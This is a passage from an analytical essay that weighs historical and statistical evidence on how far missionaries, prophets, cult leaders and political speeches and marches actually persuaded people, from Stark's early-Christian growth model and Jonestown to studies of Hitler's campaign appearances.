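These figures don't show what would have happened without the missionaries. Bryan, Choi and Karlan (2021), in *Randomizing religion*, tested this directly in a study of 6,276 households. They worked with an evangelical Protestant organisation that served very poor households in the Philippines. Its religious programme consisted of 15 weekly half-hour lessons in Christian values and theology. The researchers randomly assigned communities to receive the religious lessons alone, the lessons with training in health and earning a living, the training alone, or nothing. This allowed them to separate the effect of the religious lessons from that of the practical help.

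Six months after the lessons ended, households that had been offered them were more religious than the others. They also had higher incomes, possibly because the lessons had increased their perseverance, but they were no more satisfied with life. By thirty months, the groups no longer differed in how intensely religious they were, but those offered the lessons were still less likely to be Catholic and more likely to be Protestant.

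In the trial, a modest amount of teaching changed some people's church affiliation for at least two and a half years, and self-selection can't explain the change. The extra fervour faded even though the change in affiliation lasted. A new congregation may keep people attending after their enthusiasm has gone, but the trial wasn't designed to test that.

Accepting the lessons also required only a fairly small change of belief. The Philippines is largely Catholic, and a Catholic who becomes a Protestant keeps the Bible, Jesus and most of the familiar stories. Stark argues that people prefer a new religion that lets them keep what they already know. For example, a Christian can join the Latter-day Saints by adding a book of scripture to the Bible, but would have to replace the Bible to join the Hare Krishnas. The trial is good evidence that organised teaching can move people between similar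 faiths, but much weaker evidence about whether it can convert them to a wholly unfamiliar one.

### How much of religious membership people inherit

Most religious people never converted to their religion. Pew Research Center's *Globally, 1 in 10 adults under 55 have left their childhood religion* estimates from surveys in 117 countries and territories that 91% of adults aged 18 to 54 still have the religion, or the lack of one, that they grew up with. Among people who grew up Hindu or Muslim, the figure is 99%.

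Pew also estimated how many people joined and left each category for every 100 who grew up in it. The last column below is calculated from those estimates. For every 100 people raised Christian, 82.9 remain Christian and 5.5 people raised outside Christianity join them, so 82.9 of the resulting 88.4 Christians grew up Christian.

| Category | Left, per 100 who grew up in it | Joined, per 100 who grew up in it | Share of present adherents who grew up in it |
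|---|---|---|---|
| Christian | 17.1 | 5.5 | 94% |
| Buddhist | 22.1 | 12.3 | 86% |
| No religion | 7.5 | 24.2 | 79% |

The share of adults who have left their childhood religion varies widely between countries. *Around the World, Many People Are Leaving Their Childhood Religions* (Lesage, Starr and Miner, 2025) covers 36 countries. In India, Israel, Nigeria and Thailand, no more than 5% of adults had left the religious group they grew up in, compared with 28% in the United States and 50% in South Korea. Most of those who switched now had no religion. In Germany, nearly 20 people had left Christianity for every one who had joined it. Even where switching is common, then, only a minority of those who switch take up a new religion. South Korea had the highest share of adults who had grown up without a religion and now had one, at 9%.

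These surveys record what people call themselves, and in some countries it is unsafe to report a change of religion. Pew Research Center notes that Algeria, Brunei, Egypt and Malaysia penalise people for leaving Islam for another religion. The categories are also broad. A Filipino Catholic who became a Protestant would still count as a Christian, so the surveys would record no change. The figures therefore understate how often people change churches, but they leave little doubt that the great majority of the world's believers got their religion from their families.

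Family ties also make people less likely to leave. Stark and Bainbridge studied a small doomsday group as well as the Latter-day Saints. In the doomsday group, 14% of members closely related to the leaders left, compared with about two-thirds of those with no relatives in the group. Relatives who left would have lost their families as well as their faith, so some may have stayed without believing very much.

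### Early Christianity at 40% a decade

If most believers inherit their religion, a young movement needs only a small surplus of converts each year to grow. In *The Rise of Christianity* (1996), Stark worked out how small that surplus could have been for the early church. He started with 1,000 Christians in AD 40 and supposed that their number grew by 40% every decade. After 31 decades, in AD 350, there would be

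1,000 × 1.4³¹ ≈ 33.9 million

Growth of 40% a decade, or about 3.4% a year, would eventually have made Christians a little over half of a Roman Empire of about 60 million people. At that rate, a congregation of 29 people would need to gain one more member a year than it lost. In 2023, Jehovah's Witnesses baptised one person for every 32 active members, but deaths and departures kept their growth to 1.3%.

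To keep growing at a steady rate, the church had to convert a much larger share of the remaining outsiders as time went on. The table assumes that the empire's population stayed at 60 million.

| Year | Christians | Share of the empire | Share of non-Christians the church must gain in the next decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,000 | 0.002% | 0.0007% |
| 100 | 7,500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |
| 200 | 218,000 | 0.4% | 0.15% |
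| 300 | 6.3 million | 10.5% | 4.7% |
| 340 | 24.2 million | 40% | 27% |

For the first two centuries, Christians needed to convert only a small fraction of non-Christians to match the growth curve. By the 340s they would have had to convert more than a quarter of the remaining pagans and Jews in ten years. The emperor Constantine had begun to favour the church in 312, so any growth in those last decades can't be credited to neighbourly persuasion alone.

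Historians dispute nearly every part of the calculation. Nobody knows how many Christians there were in AD 40, and the Acts of the Apostles gives several thousand in Jerusalem alone. The later totals are also educated guesses. Stark chose a growth rate that would connect his starting number with other historians' estimates for the fourth century, so the arithmetic shows that steady growth would have been enough to reach those estimates, but it isn't evidence that growth actually was steady.

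Growth can't have stayed at 40% per decade for much longer, because by 400 there would have been 182 million Christians, three times the population of the empire. Bart Ehrman, in *The Triumph of Christianity* (2018), argues that the church grew faster than this at the start and more slowly later. He estimates that there were 2.5 to 3.5 million Christians in 300, about half of Stark's figure. Historians also disagree about how people converted. Stark emphasised friends and relatives, but Ramsay MacMullen, in *Christianizing the Roman Empire* (1984), gave much more weight to public miracles and exorcisms, and to money and force after Constantine. Either account could produce the same totals.

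The Latter-day Saints are a useful check because their numbers are known. In Stark's table, they grew from 231,116 in 1895 to about 9.4 million in 1995, an average of 45% a decade, so a religion can keep up such growth for a century. But growth was very uneven in the early decades. Membership tripled in the 1840s, though it would have fallen slightly without the British converts, and then rose by only 18% in the 1850s. Since 1995, growth has averaged about 24% a decade. At the earlier rate, the church would have had nearly 29 million members by 2025, 11 million more than it now claims.

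### Conversion under Muslim rule

Arab armies conquered a large territory within a few decades of Muhammad's death, but the people living there took far longer to convert to Islam. Richard Bulliet estimated how long in *Conversion to Islam in the Medieval Period* (1979), using the family trees in medieval biographical dictionaries. An entry might describe a scholar as Ahmad, son of Muhammad, son of Rustam. Rustam is a Persian name and Muhammad a Muslim one, so the family had probably converted at about the time of Rustam. Bulliet dated each family's conversion by counting back the generations, and plotted the dates for hundreds of families.

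The resulting curve for Iran, which the Arabs had conquered by about 650, is S-shaped. Fewer than 10% had converted by 750. The share reached about 40% in the middle of the ninth century and approached 100% by the end of the eleventh. Between 750 and 850 the share grew by about 1.4% a year, less than half the rate Stark supposed for the early Christians. Bulliet thought that conversion spread through contact with Muslims, which would explain the shape, because there were few converts to meet at first and few people left to convert at the end.

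The dictionaries mostly list scholars and other notables from towns, who may have converted earlier or later than villagers. More seriously, they omit families who never became Muslim, so the curve has to end at 100%. It shows when the families that eventually converted did so, but can't show what share of all Iranians were Muslim at a given date.

Even with those doubts, the slow start is striking because the rulers were Muslims, non-Muslims paid a special tax, and converts could hope for better careers. It probably still took about two centuries for half of the families in Bulliet's records to convert to Islam.

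### Why slow conversion can be enough

A mass religion is poor evidence that its founder, or anyone else, could reliably convince people. A movement can grow large even if nearly everyone it approaches rejects it, as long as it keeps gaining a few converts for every hundred members and their children stay.

Keeping members' children matters as much to a religion's growth as winning converts. Suppose the early church gained converts equal to 3.4% of its membership every year, and 3% of its members died every year. If enough of the members' children stayed to replace the dead, 1,000 Christians would become about 34 million in 310 years, but if none stayed, there would be fewer than 4,000.

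## Historical cases of prophets and cult leaders who won devoted followings

Missionaries convert few of the people they meet, and most large religions took generations to grow, but a handful of prophets won converts much faster. Their followers gave up property, food or their lives for claims with little evidence. In one case, most of the men in a nation took part.

### Sabbatai Zevi (1665–66)

Sabbatai Zevi, a Jewish scholar from Smyrna in the Ottoman Empire, first claimed to be the messiah in 1648, and for 17 years hardly anyone believed him. In his exalted moods he broke religious law in public, and in Salonica he staged a wedding between himself and a Torah scroll. The rabbis of Smyrna and Salonica drove him out of their cities.

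In 1665 Sabbatai Zevi visited Nathan of Gaza, a young mystic with a reputation for healing troubled souls. Nathan told Zevi that he really was the messiah, and wrote to Jewish communities abroad to announce it. Within about a year there were believers from Yemen to Amsterdam.

Nathan's readers already accepted most of what he told them. Jews prayed daily for the messiah, and a popular school of mysticism taught that their prayers had nearly finished repairing a broken world. Beginning in 1648, Cossack armies had massacred tens of thousands of Jews in Ukraine. Gershom Scholem, whose *Sabbatai Sevi* (1973) is the standard history, doubted that the massacres were the main cause of the enthusiasm, because it was just as strong in places that were safe and prosperous.

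Jews who believed Sabbatai Zevi was the messiah fasted, did penance and prepared to leave for the Holy Land. The memoirist Glückel of Hameln recalled that her father-in-law gave up his house and sent two casks of linen and dried food to Hamburg for the voyage. Nobody counted the believers. The historian Gershom Scholem thought they were a majority in most communities, but some later historians think he exaggerated. Sceptics had reason to keep quiet. In Smyrna, a crowd attacked the house of a prominent opponent.

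In September 1666 the sultan's court made Sabbatai Zevi choose between death and Islam, and he became a Muslim. Most believers gradually returned to ordinary Judaism. His prophet, Nathan of Gaza, taught that the messiah had converted to enter the realm of evil and redeem it from within, and a minority accepted this. In 1683 several hundred families in Salonica also converted to Islam, and their descendants remained a separate community into the twentieth century.

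### The Millerites (1843–44)

William Miller, a Baptist farmer from New York State, calculated the date of Christ's return from a verse in the Book of Daniel that says the sanctuary will be cleansed after 2,300 days. He took each day to mean a year and counted from 457 BC, when a Persian king issued a decree about Jerusalem. Subtracting 457 from 2,300 gives 1843, but there was no year zero, so the answer should have been 1844. Miller's followers made that correction, and after his original deadline passed in March 1844, they settled on 22 October of that year.

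Miller's audience already believed that the Bible was true and that Christ would return, so he mainly had to persuade them that he had calculated the date correctly. Joshua Himes, a Boston minister, helped him by printing Adventist newspapers in huge numbers. The country had been through a long depression, but nobody forced anyone to believe, and some churches expelled members who believed.

Some farmers left their crops in the fields that autumn, and some shopkeepers closed their businesses. Miller put the number of believers at about 50,000, and other estimates are several times higher.

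After October, Miller admitted he was wrong about the date but went on expecting Christ. Others decided that the date was right and that Christ had begun a new stage of his work in heaven, where nobody could see it. Melton (1985), in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation*, cites the movement's several million modern heirs as proof that it outlived its failure. But the Seventh-day Adventist church, the largest to come out of the movement, had only about 3,500 members when it organised in 1863. Its modern members are later converts and their descendants, so their number is weak evidence of how many original believers kept their faith.

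### The Xhosa cattle-killing (1856–57)

In April 1856 Nongqawuse, a Xhosa girl of about 15 in what is now South Africa's Eastern Cape, reported meeting strangers near a river mouth. They told her that the dead would rise and bring new herds and grain, but that people first had to kill all their cattle, destroy their grain and stop planting, because witchcraft had tainted everything they owned.

The Xhosa had recently lost a war and much of their land to the British, and a lung disease from Europe was killing their cattle. They already sacrificed animals to their ancestors, and earlier prophets had also told them to kill cattle. Many had heard that Russians had killed George Cathcart, the British general who had defeated the Xhosa, and concluded that the Russians were their ancestors coming to help. Nongqawuse's uncle interpreted her messages, and the king, Sarhili, endorsed them.

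Jeff Peires estimates in *The Dead Will Arise* (1989) that about 85% of adult Xhosa men killed their cattle, some 400,000 animals in all, and that about 40,000 people starved. The 85% figure can't be precise, and it includes men who gave in to their chiefs or to threats from neighbours. Peires also considers the cattle disease a necessary cause. This makes sense, since a man who expects to lose his herd anyway gives up less by slaughtering it.

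The first date set for the resurrection passed in August 1856, and others followed until February 1857. Believers blamed each failure on the people who had kept their cattle, and the killing continued. By then a man who had slaughtered half his herd could only hope to get it back by slaughtering the rest. Famine ended the movement, and the colonial governor, George Grey, used the famine to take land and push survivors into working for settlers.

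### Peoples Temple (1978)

Jim Jones, a minister from Indiana, preached racial equality and socialism, staged miraculous healings and let his followers think he was divine. Many members were Black Americans from Pentecostal and Baptist churches, and others were young white people on the left. Jones told them the United States was preparing concentration camps, and about 1,000 moved to Jonestown, the settlement his church built in the Guyanese jungle.

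In November 1978 gunmen from the settlement killed a visiting congressman, Leo Ryan, and four of his companions. Jones told the residents that soldiers would come and torture their children, and that they should die first. More than 900 people died, most of them from cyanide. Barker notes that they had rehearsed the ritual several times. The killing began with babies, who had the poison squirted down their throats.

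The deaths at Jonestown are weaker evidence of total devotion than people often assume. Nearly 300 of the dead were under 17 and could not meaningfully consent. Armed guards surrounded the adults, who had no practical way home. Barker writes that several people were shot while trying to escape, though later accounts report gunshot wounds on only two of the bodies at the settlement, Jones's and a nurse's. On a recording of the final meeting, a member named Christine Miller argues for staying alive and others shout her down. Some of the adults clearly died willingly, but no one knows how many.

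Nobody who died could find out whether the soldiers would have come. The church dissolved soon afterwards.

### Aum Shinrikyo (1984–95)

Shoko Asahara began as a yoga teacher in Tokyo in the 1980s. He claimed that he could levitate, that he had reached enlightenment and that only his followers would survive a coming world war. He drew on yoga, esoteric Buddhism and the prophecies of Nostradamus, which a Japanese bestseller had popularized in the 1970s.

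By 1995 Aum had about 10,000 members in Japan and reportedly more in Russia. More than 1,000 of the Japanese members had given up their property and families to live in its communes, where leaders used isolation, drugs and sleep deprivation. They also had a member killed when he wanted to leave. In March 1995 five senior members released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. Most members did not know about the plan.

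The war Asahara predicted did not come. Most Aum members left after the arrests, and Japan executed him in 2018. Aum's successor groups have had roughly 1,600 members in recent years, but many of them joined after the attack, so that figure doesn't show how many original members stayed.

### How much the leaders contributed

No record shows how many people any of these leaders approached. The best available figures are shares of a whole population.

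| Case | Followers | Population | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xhosa cattle-killing | Men who killed their cattle | Adult Xhosa men | About 85% |
| Sabbatai Zevi | Believers, never counted | Jews in most communities | Over half, according to Scholem |
| Millerites | About 50,000 | 19 million Americans | 0.3% |
| Peoples Temple | 3,000 to 5,000 at its height | 22 million Californians | About 0.02% |
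| Aum Shinrikyo | About 10,000 in Japan | 125 million Japanese | 0.008% |

The two movements that won over the largest shares of their communities depended least on a leader's personal gifts. Nongqawuse was a teenager with no following of her own. Sabbatai was presumably as magnetic in 1655 as he was in 1665, but he had failed to win a following then. He gained one through Nathan's reputation, as Nongqawuse did through Sarhili's authority. Both prophets also told people that something they already hoped for was about to happen.

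Jones and Asahara asked people to accept much more on their personal authority. Very few did, but the two men had far more control over those who did. Once members had handed over their savings and moved into a commune, the leader decided what they heard and whom they met, and could gradually get them to do things they would have refused to do at the start.

This pattern could be a coincidence, since there are only five cases, all chosen because they were extreme. But it fits a wider review of failed prophecies, *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (Kelly, 2025), which finds that groups whose prophecies rest on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, fare better after a failure than groups that rely on a leader's revelations or claims to divinity.

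### *When Prophecy Fails*

Much of the modern thinking about failed prophecies comes from a study of one small group near Chicago. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, describes what happened to the followers of Dorothy Martin, a housewife who wrote down messages that she thought came from extraterrestrials. According to the messages, a great flood would come on 21 December 1954, and flying saucers would rescue believers beforehand.

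The psychologists had a surprising prediction of their own. They thought that a failed prophecy could strengthen belief, and that believers would then look for converts, because each new convert would make the belief seem more likely to be true. They expected this only when five conditions held:

1. The believers were deeply convinced.
2. They had taken steps that were hard to undo.
3. The prediction was specific enough to fail.
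4. They could not deny that it had failed.
5. They had other believers to support them.

To test this, the three men and several paid observers joined the group while pretending to believe.

Martin's most important followers were Charles Laughead, a doctor at Michigan State's health centre, and his wife Lillian. Charles lost his job for promoting her teachings. Of the 33 people who attended meetings at the Laugheads' home, the book classes eight as heavily committed and says 18 could hardly be called members.

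On the night of 20 December, believers gathered at Martin's house. They had removed the metal from their clothes and learned a password. No saucer came. Early the next morning Martin received a message that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. According to the book, believers who had avoided reporters now telephoned them, and of the 11 who had waited at the house, only two gave up their belief completely. Most members who had been elsewhere, without the group's support, lost theirs.

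### What Kelly found in the archive

In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, Kelly (2025) checks this account against Festinger's newly unsealed papers and concludes that every major claim in the book is false.

The group had been looking for converts all along. In April and May 1954, Martin's messages included instructions to "spread the news" and search for followers. She tried to recruit high-school students and clashed with the local police over it. According to the book, none of the more than fifty recipients of Charles Laughead's first announcement published it, but Kelly found it in the September issue of the magazine *Roundhouse*.

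Kelly also shows that the psychologists applied a double standard. In early December, Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell cemetery plots. On 18 December she spent an hour and a half with an air force sergeant. The book treats the first visit as evidence that the group did little recruiting and the second as evidence that it did a lot.

Some of Kelly's other examples are weaker because they come from 18 and 19 December, after the saucers had first failed to arrive as predicted. The psychologists could argue that disappointment had already set in by then, but the evidence from the spring is much harder for them to explain.

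Riecken's interference is the most damaging finding. Martin's followers revered him as "Brother Henry", and he encouraged this by claiming to belong to two spiritual brotherhoods. After the saucers failed to appear, he mocked Martin's first attempt to explain why and walked out. Laughead followed him, and Riecken asked for help with his doubts. "I've turned my back on the world. I can't afford to doubt," Laughead replied, in a speech that Riecken took as confirmation of the theory. Riecken then went back inside and announced that his doubts had gone. Martin brightened and began to write the message about the cancelled flood.

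The best-known example of believers explaining away a failure came just after a researcher demanded a better explanation and then pretended to regain his faith. Other observers had already strengthened the group's beliefs. One of them, Liz Williams, invented a dream in which a luminous man saved her from a flood, and Martin took her arrival as independent confirmation. According to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the researchers made up about a third of the group.

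Kelly reports that the group soon dissolved and stopped looking for converts. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she "really didn't expect to be picked up physically". She later taught for decades as Sister Thedra. The 24 volumes that her later followers compiled contain no defense of the prophecy or the message about the reprieve.

Kelly calls this a recantation, which seems slightly too strong, because Martin was denying that she had expected a physical rescue, not admitting that the message was wrong. Laughead told the same magazine that perhaps their spirits had been lifted, and Kelly found no record that either of the Laugheads formally recanted. Most of the other members are known only by pseudonyms, so there is little evidence about them. But if any of them kept believing in the prophecy for long, they left no sign of it, and the book's claim of a "firm, unshaken and lasting"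 faith looks indefensible.

Kelly also accuses the psychologists of deliberately misrepresenting the case. Their notes show that they knew about the earlier recruiting and their own interference, and they left much of this out of their account. Within a year, Festinger changed the story, writing in *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance* (1957) that the group had 25 to 30 members who "believed completely" in the messages. This is serious misconduct, although the psychologists may still have convinced themselves that their main conclusion was right.

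### Whether the wider theory survives

Defenders of the theory say it never depended on Martin's group. QOSHE's *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), a column co-written by Cindy Harmon-Jones, points to thousands of later experiments on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with what they do. In one, Christians read an article claiming to show that Jesus was not the son of God. Those who accepted the article as genuine later expressed stronger belief in his divinity. The column adds that the theory predicts stronger belief only under the five conditions, and does not predict that it will last forever.

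This is a fair defence of dissonance as a general idea, but it offers weaker support for the claim about prophecy. The psychologists believed that Martin's group met all five conditions, so the conditions can't explain why it fell apart. And the readers in the experiment on Jesus's divinity had believed in it since childhood and had churches and families to support them.

The historian Aaron Gulyas made a different objection, telling The Debrief that Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs after the failure. Kelly had already argued in an archival paper that such beliefs are irrelevant, because by the psychologists' own standard only belief in Martin's specific prophecy counts. Kelly is right about the book, but both kinds of belief matter to the question of how long unsupported beliefs last. The belief in the flood died within weeks or months, while the belief that extraterrestrials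 were sending messages lasted for decades. Martin and the Laugheads already held the second belief before they met.

### What other groups did after a failed prophecy

Other groups give little support to the idea that failed prophecies lead to more recruiting. A Pentecostal group that expected an apocalypse around 1960 did not start looking for converts when the apocalypse didn't come. Kelly cites two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses that found that failed predictions reduced or harmed their preaching. Melton generally thinks that religious groups survive such failures, but he saw no noticeable rise in recruiting in the Universal Link, an international network that had expected a revelation involving nuclear energy by Christmas 1967.

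The most detailed evidence comes from *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy* (Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues, 1997), which follows a small Baha'i sect in Montana through 20 failed predictions. The sect's leader, Leland Jensen, was a chiropractor who had his first revelation while in prison for sexually molesting a 15-year-old patient. He announced that nuclear war would begin on 29 April 1980, and his followers built fallout shelters and handed out thousands of leaflets.

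When nothing happened, Jensen told his followers to teach as never before and brought a large box of books for them to distribute, but nobody took any. Recruiting stopped, attendance at meetings fell sharply, and the branches in Wyoming and Arkansas disbanded. Yet nobody defected for six months, and those who then left usually blamed doctrinal disputes or personal quarrels.

Jensen and his deputy, Neal Chase, behaved much more as Festinger would have expected. They issued press releases after every failure, explaining that the prophecy had come true spiritually, that the date was slightly off, or that God had been testing them. After a long run of failures, Chase claimed "a 100 percent track record". Ordinary members learned to protect themselves in advance. By 1986 they were pointing out that Jensen was only a man and could be wrong, and in the 1990s they made hardly any preparations. By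 1996 Balch and colleagues could find only one member who still put much emphasis on the predictions, although the others still believed in Jensen's mission.

Melton argues that members of groups built around a prophecy share a whole view of the world and a circle of friends, and that the prediction is only one part of this. When the prediction fails, he argues, they keep the rest by deciding that the event took place where nobody could see it. In 1814, for example, the English prophet Joanna Southcott, aged 64, announced that she would give birth to a holy child called Shiloh. She had a false pregnancy and died. A disciple said that the child had gone straight from the womb to heaven, and most of her followers stayed.

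Kelly argues in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* that survivorship bias skews the evidence, because scholars can study groups that lasted much more easily than groups that fell apart. Even in the published case studies, the most common outcome was that the group ended. Of the five groups that Melton cited as survivors, Kelly says, two disintegrated immediately, one lost most of its strength, and the fate of another can't be verified.

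The objection is convincing about frequency, but some groups clearly do survive. Some Lubavitch Hasidim, members of a Jewish movement based in Brooklyn, still believe that their rabbi, who died in 1994, is the messiah. The Witnesses have survived several disappointed expectations. Chryssides (2010), in *How Prophecy Succeeds*, argues that they don't think of prophecy as a prediction that can fail. Both groups had a large community and an old scripture to rely on, which Martin's followers did not.

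A group can also look more fervent after a failure because its more sceptical members have left. Callahan (2026) makes this point about Martin's followers in *The Appeal of the Irrational*. One new follower, whom the psychologists called Manya, went out for a drink with her boyfriend after the first missed landing and never came back.

The Xhosa are probably the best historical example of people becoming more committed to a prophecy after it failed, since they kept killing cattle for months after the first predicted date passed. They had also risked far more than Martin's followers, and could blame the failure on neighbours who had not yet obeyed.

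### How often equally gifted leaders fail

These histories show that people can make enormous sacrifices for an unsupported belief, and that most of a community can do so at once. We can't use them to estimate how often a leader with Jones's gifts would succeed, because nobody recorded the leaders who failed.

The successful leaders often failed too. Sabbatai had 17 unsuccessful years. In 1990 Asahara and 24 of his followers ran for the Japanese parliament, and all of them lost. Asahara received 1,783 votes in a Tokyo district with hundreds of thousands of voters. Jensen claimed to have thousands of followers around the world, but his sect probably never had more than 200 members in the United States.

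Experts have also been poor at predicting which leaders would be dangerous. Barker reports that Peoples Temple did not appear in anti-cult groups' literature before 1978, though the groups mentioned it constantly afterwards.

It is hard to estimate even roughly how often leaders win extreme devotion. If 700 new religions appeared every year, the low end of David Barrett's estimate, there would have been 28,000 in the 40 years before the Tokyo attack. If ten of them produced devotion as extreme as that at Jonestown, the rate would be one in 2,800 new religions. The rate among gifted leaders could be far higher, since most founders may not have been gifted. Researchers can at least compare the places where Hitler gave speeches with the places where he didn't, but nobody has a comparable record of the towns where leaders like Jim Jones spoke and won no followers.

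## How far political speeches and radio broadcasts moved audiences

In 1925 Adolf Hitler gave such a fiery speech at the relaunch of the Nazi party that Bavaria banned him from speaking in public, and many other German states did the same. Bavaria lifted its ban in March 1927. Over the next six years Hitler made 455 public appearances, to crowds totaling at least 4.5 million. The Nazis' share of the national vote rose from less than 3% in 1928 to more than 37% in July 1932.

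Many historians have inferred from this rise that the speeches worked. In *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, Selb and Munzert (2018) tested this by comparing places where Hitler spoke with places where he didn't. If any campaign speeches could win many votes, his should have, because he had a reputation as a spellbinding orator, used loudspeakers and later an aeroplane, and campaigned far more than his rivals.

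### Hitler's speeches

Hitler chose where to speak, so simply comparing Nazi votes in the places he did and didn't visit would be misleading. He favoured places with many voters and, from April 1932, a nearby airfield. Selb and Munzert therefore used difference-in-differences, which compares changes over time instead of levels. For example, if the Nazi vote rose from 10% to 22% in the counties Hitler visited and from 14% to 25% in the others, the increases would be 12 and 11 percentage points, and the estimated effect of a visit would be 1 point.

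The subtraction removes fixed differences between the two groups of counties and anything that raised the Nazi vote equally in both. It gives the right answer only if the vote would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the visits. To make that more likely, Selb and Munzert matched each visited county with an unvisited one that Hitler had been about equally likely to visit. They accounted for the number of voters, the closeness of the last contest, the earlier Nazi vote, the strength of the local party, the distance to an airfield, and any speeches there by Joseph Goebbels, the party's second most important speaker.

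The study of Hitler's speeches used election results for 1,000 counties and towns. A place counted as visited if its centre was within ten kilometres of a speech. Other nearby places were left out of the comparison group because voters there might have travelled to hear Hitler or talked to people who had.

Most of the estimated effects of Hitler's visits on the Nazi vote were within 1 percentage point of zero, and hardly any were distinguishable from chance. Between 1930 and July 1932, when the party made its greatest gains, its vote grew slightly less in the places he visited than in the matched places. Visits were no more effective when they were repeated or drew large crowds. The largest estimated effect was on turnout in 1930, which the visits lowered by 2.4 points. The Communists seem to have suffered most, perhaps because Nazi violence around the speeches kept their supporters at home.

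The exception was the presidential runoff of April 1932. The incumbent, Paul von Hindenburg, did not campaign in person and limited the campaign to six days. Hitler chartered a plane and made 21 appearances across the country, as many as five in a day. He lost by 16 points, but according to the Hertie School's *Hitler’s campaign appearances had little effect on election results*, the appearances won him an extra one to two percentage points near the places where he spoke.

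The runoff result deserves some caution because Selb and Munzert couldn't check whether the visited and matched places had been changing in parallel beforehand. They could do this for most of the parliamentary elections, but Hitler had not stood in the previous presidential election. They also tested five pairs of elections, which made it more likely that at least one would show a positive result by chance. The speeches may have worked better in the runoff because the campaign was short and one-sided, but one election can't confirm this.

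### What a comparison of places could miss

A speech could have a small effect on a county's vote but a much larger effect on the people who heard it. Suppose a tenth of a county's voters heard Hitler, and 70% of them did not already support him. If he won over one in seven of those non-supporters, the Nazi vote in the county would rise by only 1 percentage point. That would be a persuasion rate of about 14%, which is high for one evening. Nobody knows how many of each county's voters attended, so we can't calculate the actual rate. Many in the crowd were presumably Nazis already, which would have left fewer people to convert.

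Another objection is that the speeches won votes nationwide, through the press. If newspaper reports of Hitler's tours raised the Nazi vote by 5 points everywhere, the subtraction would remove all 5. Selb and Munzert reply that the Nazis had no access to state radio, most public media were hostile to them, their national newspaper had a low circulation, and Germany's press was mostly regional. This makes a large national effect less likely, although hostile reports can still make a politician famous.

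The timing of the speaking bans doesn't show whether Hitler's speeches won votes either. Prussia, by far the largest state, still banned him from speaking in May 1928, when the Nazis did badly in the national election. He could speak there by the next election, in September 1930, but the Depression had also begun by then.

Hitler's speeches may also have mattered most to people who were already Nazis, by inspiring them to give money, recruit neighbours and make speeches themselves. Selb and Munzert found that local party organisations grew no faster in places he had visited than elsewhere over the following parliamentary term. But their samples of membership records were too small to detect a surge just after a speech, and they did not test the effect on donations. Activists from towns he did not visit could also have travelled to hear him, which would make an effect harder to detect.

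The study is therefore strong evidence that a visit from Hitler rarely swung a district, but much weaker evidence that his charisma contributed little to the party's rise. A movement may need a leader its activists adore even if the leader's speeches convert few people outside it. That would fit the case of Sabbatai Zevi, whose movement grew through other people's letters and reputations.

### Nazi marches in Hamburg

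Speeches mostly reach people who choose to attend, whereas a march passes everyone who lives on its route. On 17 and 20 April 1932, about 13,000 people took part in two Nazi marches through Hamburg, the second by torchlight. Caprettini, Caesmann and colleagues (*Going Viral*, 2025) traced the routes from police records and newspapers, and used the city's address book to locate 400,000 households. They compared changes in the Nazi vote at 622 polling stations according to how many of each station's voters lived within 200 metres of a march.

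The Nazi vote rose by about 1 percentage point more where every household was that close than where none were. The main estimates support this figure, with a range of 0.5 to 1.6 points, although the paper's introduction gives almost 2. For comparison, the average rise across Hamburg after the marches was 5.6 points. The extra gain was still there in March 1933, nearly a year later.

The persuasion rate is about 1.4% if we count everyone within 200 metres of the march as reached and assume the Nazis started with the 30% of the vote that Hitler had won in the city ten days earlier. If only half the people within that distance noticed the march, the rate would be about 2.8%.

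The average effect was small, but voters reacted in opposite ways depending on how much support the Nazis already had in their area. Where the Nazis had 35 to 40% of the vote before the marches, their share passed 40% in July at 77% of polling stations on the routes, compared with 66% elsewhere. Where they had 15 to 20%, the marches seem to have backfired, since their share passed 20% at 38% of stations on the routes, compared with 44% elsewhere. Caprettini and colleagues put the dividing line at a Nazi vote share of about 29%. The areas below it were more working-class and more Communist, and residents may have disliked seeing uniformed Nazis in their streets.

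Caprettini and colleagues also tried to measure how the effect of the marches spread by word of mouth. They used deaths in the influenza epidemic of 1918 to infer which neighbourhoods had been in contact with each other. If deaths in two neighbourhoods rose and fell together, people from the two had probably been mixing. Neighbourhoods with such links to the marching routes also swung towards the Nazis, even if no march had come near them. This indirect effect grew from about a third of the total in July to about half in November.

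The evidence for this spread is weaker than the evidence for the direct effect. Neighbourhoods that mixed in 1918 also tended to have similar residents, who might have reacted alike to the events of 1932 without speaking to each other. Caprettini and colleagues adjusted for occupation and signs of wealth, and compared the real routes with 500 simulated ones, but the pattern of flu infections in 1918 is still a rough guide to who talked politics with whom 14 years later.

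They suggest that spread and backlash explain why Selb and Munzert found so little effect. Spread could well be part of the explanation, because it makes visited and unvisited places more alike. Backlash is a weaker explanation, because distance from Hitler's speeches in and around Hamburg did not produce the same split between friendly and hostile areas.

It is also unclear what the marches persuaded people of. Turnout didn't change, so the marches probably won voters from other parties rather than getting more Nazi supporters to the polls. Caprettini and colleagues think they impressed middle-class voters by making the Nazis look disciplined and well organised. A voter could believe that, with some justification, without believing in a Jewish conspiracy. One young woman who saw a Nazi march remembered "a burning desire to belong to these people", which describes a wish to join a group more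 than a change of belief.

### Father Coughlin's broadcasts

Radio let a speaker reach the same people every week. Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest in Michigan, had about 30 million weekly listeners in the 1930s. He had once supported Franklin Roosevelt, but by the 1936 presidential election he was attacking Roosevelt on the air and supporting William Lemke of the new Union Party. Roosevelt and his allies were free to reply, and Roosevelt was also a gifted broadcaster.

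Wang (2021), in *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion*, measured the effect of Coughlin's broadcasts using differences in signal strength caused by terrain. Two counties equally far from a transmitter can receive very different signals if a ridge blocks one of them. Wang compared 1,978 counties outside the South by the strength of Coughlin's signal, after adjusting for how strong it would have been without terrain in the way.

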